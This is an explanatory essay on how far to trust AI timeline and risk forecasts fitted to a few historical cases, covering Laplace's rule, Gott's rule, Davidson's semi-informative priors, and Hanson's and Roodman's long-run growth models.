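# How much to trust AI risk and timeline models fitted to a handful of historical cases

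## What does it mean to fit a forecast to a handful of historical cases?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers have tried to forecast when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Some ask experts, and some extrapolate trends in computing power. Others collect earlier upheavals, note a few features of each, and look for a pattern that they can apply to AI. But there have been few upheavals of that size, and a statistical model can fit all of them and still predict the next one badly.

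Suppose an analyst wants to know how long AI will take to raise productivity across the economy after its first practical use. She picks five earlier technologies and gives each two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much firms had to rebuild their workplaces to use it and one for how fast its price fell.

| Transition | Rebuilding needed | Speed of price fall | Years to broad productivity gains |
|---|---|---|---|
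| Printing press | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Steam power | 4 | 2 | 62 |
| Railways | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Electrification | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Computers | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Only one of these numbers comes from research: the lag between the electrification of US factories and productivity gains across the sector. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put it at two to four decades in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and the table uses the middle of that range. The other numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

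Each row is a case. The two scored features are the predictors, and the last column is the outcome. Fitting a model means choosing a weight for each predictor, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum comes close to the outcomes in the table. The usual method, least squares, picks the numbers that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Here it gives:

years = 85 + 5 × rebuilding − 20 × price fall

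For computers, the equation gives 85 + 10 − 80 = 15 years, against 12 in the table. To get a forecast, the analyst scores AI on the same two features and enters the scores into the equation. If she gives AI a 4 for rebuilding and a 5 for price fall, she gets five years. A colleague who gives it a 4 on both gets 25 years. A third person, who thinks firms will need little rebuilding, enters a 2 for rebuilding and a 5 for price fall and gets minus five years, which would mean the gains arrive before the technology does. The equation has no constraint that prevents a negative result. All five past cases scored between 2 and 4 on price fall, so a 5 is outside the range of the data used to fit the equation.

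The equation is a timeline model: it gives a date, or the probability that something happens by a date. A risk model gives the probability of a bad outcome, such as a war between great powers or a catastrophe that AI causes. An analyst could build one from a similar table by replacing the last column with a yes or no, such as whether each transition set off a major war, and converting the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. People often confuse the two kinds of model because both use the same few precedents, but a risk model is harder to test. If a timeline model predicts 2030 and nothing has happened by 2031, it was wrong. If a risk model gives a 10 percent chance of disaster, either outcome is compatible with it, and a single outcome is little evidence for or against it compared with a model that gives 5 percent.

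### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

The equation misses the five lags in the table by four years on average. This is its in-sample error, the error on the cases the analyst used to fit it. AI was not one of those cases, so the error that matters for the AI forecast is the out-of-sample error, the error on cases she did not use.

An equation can fit old cases much better than it predicts new ones. Suppose historians agree on a sixth case, the motor car, with scores of 4 and 3 and a lag of 28 years. The equation predicts 45 years, which is 17 too many, while the average of the original five lags is 40, which is 12 too many. The equation is less accurate than the average on this case, although it was four times as accurate on the original five, which the average misses by about 17 years. One case can't settle which method is better, but such reversals are common with small samples.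 Forecasters call the cause overfitting, meaning that the weights reflect accidents of the five cases as well as any lasting pattern.

The average of 40 years is a naive baseline, a forecast from a simple fixed rule that a model must beat to be useful. Another common rule repeats the latest value, which here would predict 12 years for AI, the same as for the computer. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* includes both rules among the simple methods it compares, in-sample and out-of-sample. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises forecasters to test any method against reasonable alternatives and, ideally, in the situations where they will use it, which is the harder part for AI models.

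For forecasts that are probabilities, the standard measure of error is the Brier score. Write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A risk model that gave an 80 percent chance to a war that broke out and a 30 percent chance to one that did not would score (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065.

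Whether 0.065 is good depends on what a lazier forecaster would have scored. The skill score makes that comparison:

skill score = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

A baseline forecast of 50 percent for every case always scores 0.25, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.065/0.25 = 0.74. A skill of zero would mean the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill would mean it did worse.

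Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that the maximum skill score of 1 is often unattainable because the world itself is uncertain. If an event truly has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who knows this exactly will still average a Brier score of 0.21, which gives a skill score of only 0.16 against the coin-flip baseline. The more relevant problem here is that the score is biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters with independent, normally distributed errors, and measures one against the other by squared error. Their skill score should average zero, but over N cases it averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.11 with 20 cases and −0.67 with five. This happens because the score divides one forecaster's error by the baseline's. With few cases, the baseline's error is sometimes tiny by chance, which makes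 the ratio very large, and the skill score can fall without limit but can never rise above 1. A poor skill score over five cases is therefore weak evidence against a model. The plain difference between the two errors does not have this bias.

A single number such as "five years" also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next case with a stated probability. For the equation above, the textbook formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 44 years either side of the forecast, from 39 years before AI's first use to 49 years after it, even though the equation missed its own cases by an average of four years. The interval is so wide because estimating three numbers from five cases leaves only two cases' worth of information about the size of the errors, and because AI's scores lie at or beyond the edge of the data. Even this interval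 assumes that the analyst chose the right two predictors.

### Why nobody can simply add cases

If five cases are too few, it is hard to find more. On a strict reading of the definition, transformative AI has two precedents, the farming revolution and the industrial revolution. An analyst can loosen the definition to include printing or railways, but each step adds cases that look less like AI, and people dispute which ones belong in the reference class (the set of past cases treated as being of the same kind). Waiting for new cases does not help either, because the next transition on the scale of the industrial revolution may well be the one she wants to forecast.

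She can also split the existing cases, for example by treating the industrial revolution in Britain, Belgium and Germany as three rows. These rows add much less information than three independent cases would. The countries borrowed one another's machines and engineers, so anything unusual about one was probably shared by the others. Railways and steam power already overlap in the table above, since the railways ran on steam.

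Statisticians express the loss as the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that the data are worth. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a variance formula from which it follows directly. If N cases share a common correlation ρ in a forecaster's errors, then for judging that forecaster's accuracy

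effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the fifty state results in one presidential election have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they give about as much information as two independent results. If the correlation is 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than five. Adding county or precinct results barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

The historical data in the table are also uncertain. Historians have to reconstruct from patchy evidence when a technology such as steam began to raise British productivity, and by how much. For electrification, published estimates range from two to four decades. Changing that entry from 30 years to 20 and refitting the model lowers the forecast for AI (scored 4 and 5, as before) from five years to minus four and a half. Changing it to 40 raises the forecast to fourteen and a half. The choice of estimate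 for this one case can therefore move the forecast by 19 years. An ordinary prediction interval does not include this uncertainty, because the formula treats the outcomes in the table as exact.

### Why elections are a useful comparison

Forecasters of US presidential elections work with samples nearly as small. Before the 2016 vote, Jack Pitney wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *The problem with predicting presidential elections* that there had been 57 elections since George Washington. Reliable popular-vote totals existed for 48 of them, Gallup polls for 20, and the economic data that many models need for 17. Three more elections have been held since. Forecasters of Congress have the same problem. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) counted that year's midterm as only the 19th of the modern era, and with so few cases a coincidence can look like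 a trend.

A fundamentals model forecasts an election from conditions such as economic growth, presidential approval and time in office. Modelers can measure growth over a quarter or a year, and can include or drop almost any other predictor. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) argue in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?* that most such models overstate how much we can learn from past elections, because they leave out the uncertainty in their weights and in the choice of model. When Lauderdale and Linzer included both kinds of uncertainty, using the elections from 1952 to 2012, the 95 percent prediction interval for the national vote extended roughly seven points either side of the forecast, so a forecast of 52 percent would cover results from about 45 percent, a clear defeat, to about 59 percent, a landslide.

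Unlike technological revolutions, elections recur on schedule, and forecasts published beforehand are scored against the vote count. Decades of these forecasts show how models fitted to a dozen or so elections perform on the next one, and AI forecasting has no comparable record.

The election record is still short. Grimmer and colleagues asked how many elections a skilled forecaster would need to pull ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. They generously assumed that skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead, a 12.5 percent chance of being behind, and a 50 percent chance of being tied. That forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. One who is right 55 percent of the time needs 559 elections. These figures concern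 only who called the winner. The size of a model's error in vote share provides more information per election, so we can still learn something about fitted models from the election record.

Elections resemble one another far more than technological revolutions do, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Two parties compete for the same office under much the same rules, and since 1948 the winner's share of the two-party vote has stayed within about twelve points of an even split. Farming and steam power share no such structure, and the times they took to change the world differ by a factor of ten or more. A pattern from past transitions should therefore be less likely to hold for the next one, so if small-sample models struggle with elections, they should struggle with AI too. But historical models may have more room to improve on guessing the average. That guess is already quite accurate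 when outcomes hardly vary, but it is terrible when they vary enormously, and even a crude model might then beat it. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that a forecaster's results in sports or congressional races are much use for judging presidential forecasts, and AI differs even more from presidential elections. Elections can therefore show how easily a fitted model disappoints, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate for AI.

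### What AI forecasters have and have not tested

The RAND review that supplied the electrification lag is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It covers expert surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power. A short appendix entry covers forecasts from historical base rates (the share of past cases in which an event happened), describing a method that estimates the chance of AGI from the record of earlier attempts at transformative technologies. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value because AGI has no precedent. They still use the analogy with electricity, but warn that software can spread almost instantly.

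Their complaint about the whole field is that almost nobody has checked the models. AGI had not arrived, so no forecaster had a record of predicting it. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce them or to see how the answers change under other assumptions. The review rates the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low, while growth in computing power and investment rates high. (The ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, and do not measure predictive accuracy.)

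"No resolved forecasts" is slightly too strong, because predictions of AGI by dates that have now passed did resolve, and they were wrong. The review cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from earlier forecasts that had already failed. The review is not a systematic search of the literature, and language models wrote most of its prose, though people directed the work and checked the citations. It is more useful for identifying what the field hasn't done than for measuring anyone's accuracy.

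An earlier paper supports the review on that point. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should come first. Only 12 people completed the final ratings, which placed the validation of forecasts, including partly unresolved ones, among the highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues were still calling for validation, through independent replication of the leading models, competing models with different structures, and tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The tournaments would produce scores quickly, but the review cautions that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. A model fitted to steam engines and electrification may also make no predictions about such near-term milestones.

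## What would a naive forecaster say about AI?

Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so a naive forecaster has no past results to repeat or average. The wait for it has lasted seventy years if we count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Four simple rules use either the length of that wait or the recent trend to make a forecast for the ten years to the end of 2036.

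| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Chance of transformative AI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | next value = last value | Next year will be like this one | 0% |
| Constant growth | y × (1 + g)^k | The growth rate stays where it is | 0% for economic growth; for computing power, it depends on a threshold |
| Laplace's rule | k ÷ (n + k + 1) | Every year has the same unknown chance of success | 12.3% |
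| Gott's rule | k ÷ (n + k) | Today is a random moment in the wait | 12.5% |

Here n is the number of years without success (70), k is the number of years ahead (10), y is some measured quantity and g is its yearly growth rate.

### No change and constant growth

Transformative AI did not arrive in 2026, so under the no-change rule it will not arrive in 2027 or any later year. Using the past average leads to the same forecast, since no successes in seventy years is a frequency of zero. This forecast has been right seventy times in a row, but it treats a short record as proof. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of someone who has seen the sun rise three times and has no grounds for certainty that it will rise a fourth.

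Constant growth needs something to measure. US output per person has grown steadily for about 150 years, and at 2 percent a year it will be 22 percent higher in ten years and double in 35. If transformative AI would show up as a jump in the growth rate, a constant rate excludes it by assumption, and the answer is zero again. (Models that let the growth rate itself rise reach very different answers.)

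An analyst can apply the same rule to computing power, but then she has to decide how much is enough:

years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Davidson uses two speculative reference points. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, and the nervous systems of all animals performed perhaps 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³. If the largest run doubled in size every year, it would pass the first point in under two years and the second in 2078. This gap of more than half a century comes entirely from the guess about the threshold. Davidson treats each point only as a level by which success might be as likely as not. Extrapolation works better when the target is a measurable quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

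### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, wanted a forecast from a record of successes and failures and nothing else. Suppose that every trial has the same chance of success, that nobody knows this chance, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

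(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the share of successes. After seventy years of AI research with no successes, it gives a probability of success in the next year of 1/72, or about 1.4 percent.

For ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Almost all the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success in the ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. A constant 1.4 percent a year would give about 13 percent. Laplace's rule gives less because each further failure lowers the estimate for the next year.

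### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that we can forecast how much longer something will last from its age alone. If an observer comes upon it at a random moment in its lifetime, the share of the lifetime already gone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n years, the end will come within k more years only if that share is above n ÷ (n + k), which has a probability of k ÷ (n + k). With 70 years of waiting for transformative AI so far, the chance that it arrives within 10 more is 10/80, or 12.5 percent.

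The rule also gives a 95 percent prediction interval of 1.8 to 2,730 years for the rest of the wait, which is so wide that it is likely to contain the true value but is hard to use.

The two rules agree closely because they are nearly the same rule, so their agreement is not extra evidence for the figure. If Laplace's trials are months instead of years, the ten-year probability is 120/961, or 12.49 percent. As the trials get shorter, it approaches Gott's 12.5 percent.

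Today may not be a random moment in the wait for AI, because far more people ask about AI timelines now than in 1960. If the number of people asking grows exponentially until AI arrives, a person picked at random from among them will probably live near the end of the wait, and the median remaining wait is one doubling time of that number. A forecaster who uses only the elapsed time also ignores other relevant knowledge, which is a problem outside AI too. Davidson gives the example of someone who hears that a new building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for one more, even though most buildings last much longer.

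### Moving the clock and changing the trials

Neither rule specifies when to start counting or what counts as a trial. Davidson applied Laplace's rule at the end of 2020, with 64 failed years so far and 16 years left until 2036, and got 16/81, about 20 percent. Starting the count in 1800, with the industrial revolution, lowered the estimate to 7 percent. Starting it in 2000, roughly when a machine with the estimated processing power of a human brain first cost as little as a billion dollars, raised the estimate to 43 percent.

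The table repeats the exercise for the ten years from the end of 2026.

| What the analyst counts | Chance of success by end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1800 | 4% |
| Calendar years since 1956 | 12% |
| Calendar years since 2000 | 27% |
| Researcher-years, with the total growing 11% a year | 65% |
| Computing operations, with the total doubling every year | 99.9% |

The last two rows are high because most of the trials lie in the future, and Laplace's rule gives a higher chance of success when a larger share of the trials is still to come. If the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11 percent a year, it nearly triples in a decade, so about 65 percent of all the work done by 2036 is still ahead. The 11 percent is Davidson's working figure for growth in the number of researchers, which he took from the growth in published AI papers. The yearly doubling of computing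 is only an illustration.

All five rows apply the same formula to the same fact, that AI has not yet transformed the world, and Laplace's argument gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The formula also uses no information about AI systems themselves, so it would give the same 12 percent whether the best program could barely play draughts or could do most of a programmer's job.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

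Tom Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, to try to constrain these choices. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks readers to imagine that they went into isolation in 1956 and received one update a year, which told them only what resources were going into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asks what probability of AGI would be reasonable after 64 updates.

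Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it starts out too optimistic. Before any trials, the formula gives a 1/2 chance of success, so with yearly trials, a forecaster in 1956 would have had to give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within the first year and a 91 percent chance within the first decade. The figure for the decade also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99 percent with monthly trials and falling to 83 percent with two-year trials. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and everybody knew this in 1956. A forecaster who starts out this optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, because those failures are her only reason for doubt.

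Davidson therefore replaces the 1/2 with a number that the forecaster has to choose, the first-trial probability, written here as 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The other new quantity, v, is the number of imaginary successes added to the record, and it controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. If the forecaster's estimate starts at 1/100 and she sees fifty failures, it falls to 1/150 with v = 1, which seems a sensible reaction. It would fall to 1/600 with v = 0.1, but only to 1/105 with v = 10.

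Much more depends on N. To choose it, Davidson consults four reference classes.

The reference class he considers most relevant contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since successes are easier to remember than failures, he adjusts the probability down to a conservative 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying. An optimistic reading gives 1/50.

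Another class covers the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high chance of being built in a given year, we should expect an implausible number of transformative inventions every decade, so Davidson caps the yearly chance at about 1/100. He also looks at developments that transformed work and society. Assuming there have been two, and giving more weight to years of fast technological progress, he gets an upper limit of 1/130, though he notes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. Each year, about one in 170 of those still open was solved. This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least informative about AGI.

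He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. With v = 1 and calendar years counted from 1956, these values give the following chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Within this framework, someone could only arrive at a 1 percent chance of AGI by 2036 by believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries. The decades of failure since then would not be enough to justify that estimate.

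Davidson next changes what counts as a trial. He rejects the raw counts of researcher-years and computing that produced the highest figures above, because when inputs grow exponentially, raw counts put most of the probability within about twenty years. He instead counts each 1 percent increase in the total as a trial, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years matters as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. AI research seemed to be growing at 11 percent a year, compared with about 4.3 percent for research effort across the US economy between 1930 and 2014. That meant more trials per year than in a typical field, and raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. The chance rose to 15 percent when the trials were increases in the computing used for the largest training run, partly because computing prices were falling quickly and spending was climbing, and partly because Davidson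 gave half the weight to a late starting date for counting trials.

Finally, he combines the versions, giving 30 percent weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing, and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduces the weight of versions that gave a high probability of AGI before 2020. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He also tried cautious inputs, which give 1 percent by 2036, and aggressive ones, which give 18 percent.

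These figures are for a forecaster at the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, a year that has now passed. But his cautious scenario for computing assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that figure by 2023, according to the company's chief executive. More spending means more trials, so using current inputs would raise the probability again. The updated calendar-year version, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and seventy failures, gives 2.6 percent for the ten years to the end of 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

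### What the critics said

The obvious objection is that AI research is not a series of coin tosses with a fixed chance of success, because researchers build on earlier steps, which made AGI more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson discusses this in his report and at more length in his reply to two of its reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He built alternative models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. When he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the 4.2 percent estimate rose to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. He concludes that the results depend on the choice of inputs rather than the shape of the model, and he expects other reasonable models to change the answer by less than a factor of two.

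That reply depends on the models' assumption that the forecaster knows only that at least one achievement is missing. For all she knows, just one is left. If she knew that three independent ones were missing, each with Laplace's optimistic 1/2 at the start, the chance by 2036 would be 0.8 percent instead of 20 percent. Davidson leaves such evidence out on purpose, because he wanted to avoid judging how far AI has come. That is fair for a starting point, but his factor of two therefore doesn't cover the main disagreement, which is over how much remains to be done.

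Another academic reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50 percent, although a sensible person might treat bets on them differently. The reviewer preferred a set of weighted probability estimates and wanted more allowance for things nobody had thought of, such as a government hostile to AI or an attack on a country that was about to build AGI first. Davidson agreed that the report probably omits such considerations and offers only one perspective. He replied that he had combined the estimates into one number because he wanted to start with the simplest version. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but readers then have only the range of 1 to 18 percent to judge how unsure he was.

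The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their key assumptions at the start, with those that leave readers to find them throughout the text. Davidson's published report lists its main inputs in a table near the beginning, but he says he set the weights in that table by intuition.

Another objection is that the method would also give a respectable probability to the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that a forecaster would choose different inputs for that case, with an earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. She would, but then her judgment prevents the absurd answer much more than the formula does.

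### Is a baseline with adjustable choices still naive?

A naive baseline is supposed to be one that nobody can tune to make a favoured model look good or bad. Suppose a historical model gives a 30 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036, and an analyst computes its skill score from the squared error used in the Brier score, so that a positive score means the model beat the baseline. If AI arrives, the model scores 0.37 against the 12 percent baseline (calendar years since 1956) and −3 against the 65 percent baseline (researcher-years). If AI does not arrive, it scores about −5.3 against the 12 percent baseline and 0.79 against the 65 percent baseline. In either case, an analyst who chooses the baseline afterwards can report success or failure.

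Davidson's method has too many adjustable parameters to serve as the baseline. It also draws on past cases, including 11 research projects and two great transformations, which Davidson weighs by judgment. It is therefore a fairly modest rival to the historical models and, like them, should have to beat a simpler rule.

Laplace's rule, with one trial per calendar year counted from 1956, is the best candidate for that simpler rule. Davidson is right that its 50 percent probability for the first year was absurd. But the rule needs no estimates of research effort or computing, most people in the field accept the start date, and anyone can check the arithmetic. For the ten years to the end of 2036, it gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12 percent, which an analyst can record now.

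Laplace's rule should not be the only baseline, because it is too easy to beat over a long record. Suppose a forecaster had used it every year since 1956 and AI transforms the world in 2027. Her squared errors would total about 1.60, with nearly half a point coming from the first five years. A forecaster who had said "no change" every year would do better despite missing the transformation, with a total of exactly 1, all of it from 2027. Using Davidson's 1/300 every year would give a total of 0.995, half of one percent better than "no change". A logarithmic score would rank "no change" last, because it penalises a forecast of zero infinitely if the event happens. A fair test therefore also has to fix the scoring rule in advance, and it should require a model to beat both Laplace's rule and "no change".

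Even then, we could learn little from one arrival date for AI. A better test would apply the same rules to many earlier technologies, including those that never arrived. Davidson suggested starting with a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have given well-calibrated probabilities, but he left that test to future research.

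## How do past jumps in economic growth yield a date for transformative AI?

Laplace's rule uses no data from before 1956. Economists who study long-run growth have a far longer record, in which the world economy's doubling time fell from many thousands of years to less than twenty. If transformative AI is a change on the scale of the farming or industrial revolution, it should bring a similar acceleration in growth. An analyst can therefore fit a curve to past growth and extend it to estimate a date for transformative AI.

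The data contain nothing about AI, so she also has to assume that AI will cause the next acceleration. The economic argument for this assumption is that a shortage of workers holds growth back, because output can pay for more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI systems did the work, output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output. According to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), growth models with this change typically predict explosive growth. But the argument doesn't give a date, so she has to get one from the curve.

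### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson, who later reviewed Davidson's report, treats history as a few long periods of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits this idea to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to 2000. (The figures here come from his May 2000 revision.) People lived close to subsistence for nearly all of that time, so the older estimates are guesses about population, converted into output.

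Each growth mode is exponential, meaning that its doubling time stays the same. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and takes over because it doubles faster. Hanson tried two ways of combining the modes. One simply adds them together. The other, which he prefers, uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharply the first changes to the second. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A very large value of a gives an instant switch, and a value near zero gives a slow blend. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which is fairly sharp, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which takes centuries.

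| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Doublings of world output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC (start of the data) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is the pace that the fitted curve approaches once the slow blend is complete. No one has observed that pace, and when Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

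Hanson forecasts the speed of the next growth mode by assuming that it will outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. The economy doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting (224,000 ÷ 909 years), and it doubles 144 times as fast under industry as under farming (909 ÷ 6.3 years). Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these two ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

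The date also depends on an assumption about how long the industrial mode will last. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming overtook it, and the farming economy doubled about seven and a half times before industry did. If the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, counting from 2020, the next mode takes over in 2075 if industry lasts as many doublings as hunting did, or in 2067 if it lasts as many as farming. Other ways of extrapolating from the earlier modes give other dates.

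| How the modes combine | What repeats from an earlier mode | When the next mode takes over |
|---|---|---|
| CES | The number of doublings of the mode itself | 2067 or 2075 |
| CES | The number of doublings of world output | 1976 or 1996 |
| Plain sum | The number of doublings of world output | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |

Three of these seven dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper. He still found it hard to avoid concluding that a new mode would probably arrive within a century, if a faster mode is possible at all. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode might arrive in that time.

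### What two ratios can support

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is just the gap between two past values. A prediction interval has to allow for a third value that differs from both. Since the quantities are ratios, the natural scale is logarithmic, on which going from 10 to 100 is as big a step as going from 100 to 1,000. The calculation treats the two ratios as independent draws from one bell curve on that scale:

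- logarithms: ln 246 = 5.507 and ln 144 = 4.972
- mean: 5.24
- standard deviation: (5.507 − 4.972) ÷ √2 = 0.3783
- margin: 12.706 × 0.3783 × √(1 + 1/2) = 5.89
- 95 percent interval: from e^(5.24 − 5.89) to e^(5.24 + 5.89), or about 0.5 to 68,000

The margin is large mostly because the multiplier is 12.706. The multiplier would be about 2 in a big sample, but two numbers give only one difference, and so almost no information about how much such ratios vary.

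With a middle estimate of a 189-fold speedup, the economy would double every 12 days in the next growth mode. The interval for the doubling time runs from 49 minutes to 12 years, and the upper end would be slower than the industrial mode. Two past accelerations therefore can't rule out a slowdown as the next change in growth, at the usual standard. The same calculation for the dates 2067 and 2075 gives a range from 1983 to 2159.

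An analyst can narrow the range by assuming more. If she treats the spread between the two ratios as the true spread, the multiplier falls to 1.96 and the interval shrinks to between 76 and 468, or a doubling time of between five days and a month. But nothing in the data supports that assumption, because two draws from a very wide distribution will sometimes be close together. She could also assume that a new mode must be faster than the old one, which removes ratios below 1 but doesn't change the top of the range.

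Hanson offers a third ratio. Over the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled 152 times as fast. With three ratios, the interval is 40 to 760, which implies a doubling time between three days and eight weeks. The extra case narrows the interval a lot, but only if the analyst accepts that the evolution of brains and the growth of the world economy are examples of the same process. Hanson says the brain figures are not directly comparable.

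Even the width of the two-ratio interval is partly an accident. Both ratios use the farming doubling time of 909 years, and a modest error in that figure can make a useless forecast look precise. A longer farming doubling time would make the first ratio smaller and the second larger. At 1,200 years, the ratios would be 187 and 190, and the interval would shrink to between 151 and 236. At 700 years, the interval would run from 0.002 to 21 million. The middle estimate of 189 would not change in either case, because the farming figure cancels out of it.

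Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next century. World output grew 37-fold. The plain sum of modes predicted 35-fold growth and the CES version only 22-fold, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Yet the CES version had fitted the full data slightly better, with a squared error 8.5 percent smaller and the same number of adjustable parameters. The better fit therefore didn't produce a better forecast, although this was only one forecast, and Hanson had seen the twentieth century when he chose both formulas. He concluded that the model's estimates of timing, which any date for transformative AI would depend on, are less reliable than its estimates of growth rates.

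### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did without separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, because he considered older figures too conjectural. They start with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and end at $74 trillion. Leaving chance aside, his model is

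growth rate = s × (world output)^B

where s and B are numbers to be fitted. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. The best fit has a B of about 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long.

The world economy last doubled between 2000 and 2019. After that 19-year doubling, the next would take 13 years, then 8.9, then 6.1, and so on. The series has infinitely many doublings, but together they take only 41 years, so output would become infinite in 2060.

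Roodman's own median date for this explosion is 2047. It is earlier because his model calculates growth from the size of the economy and ignores the recent growth rate. For 2019 his curve implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year, while the actual average since 2000 was 3.7 percent.

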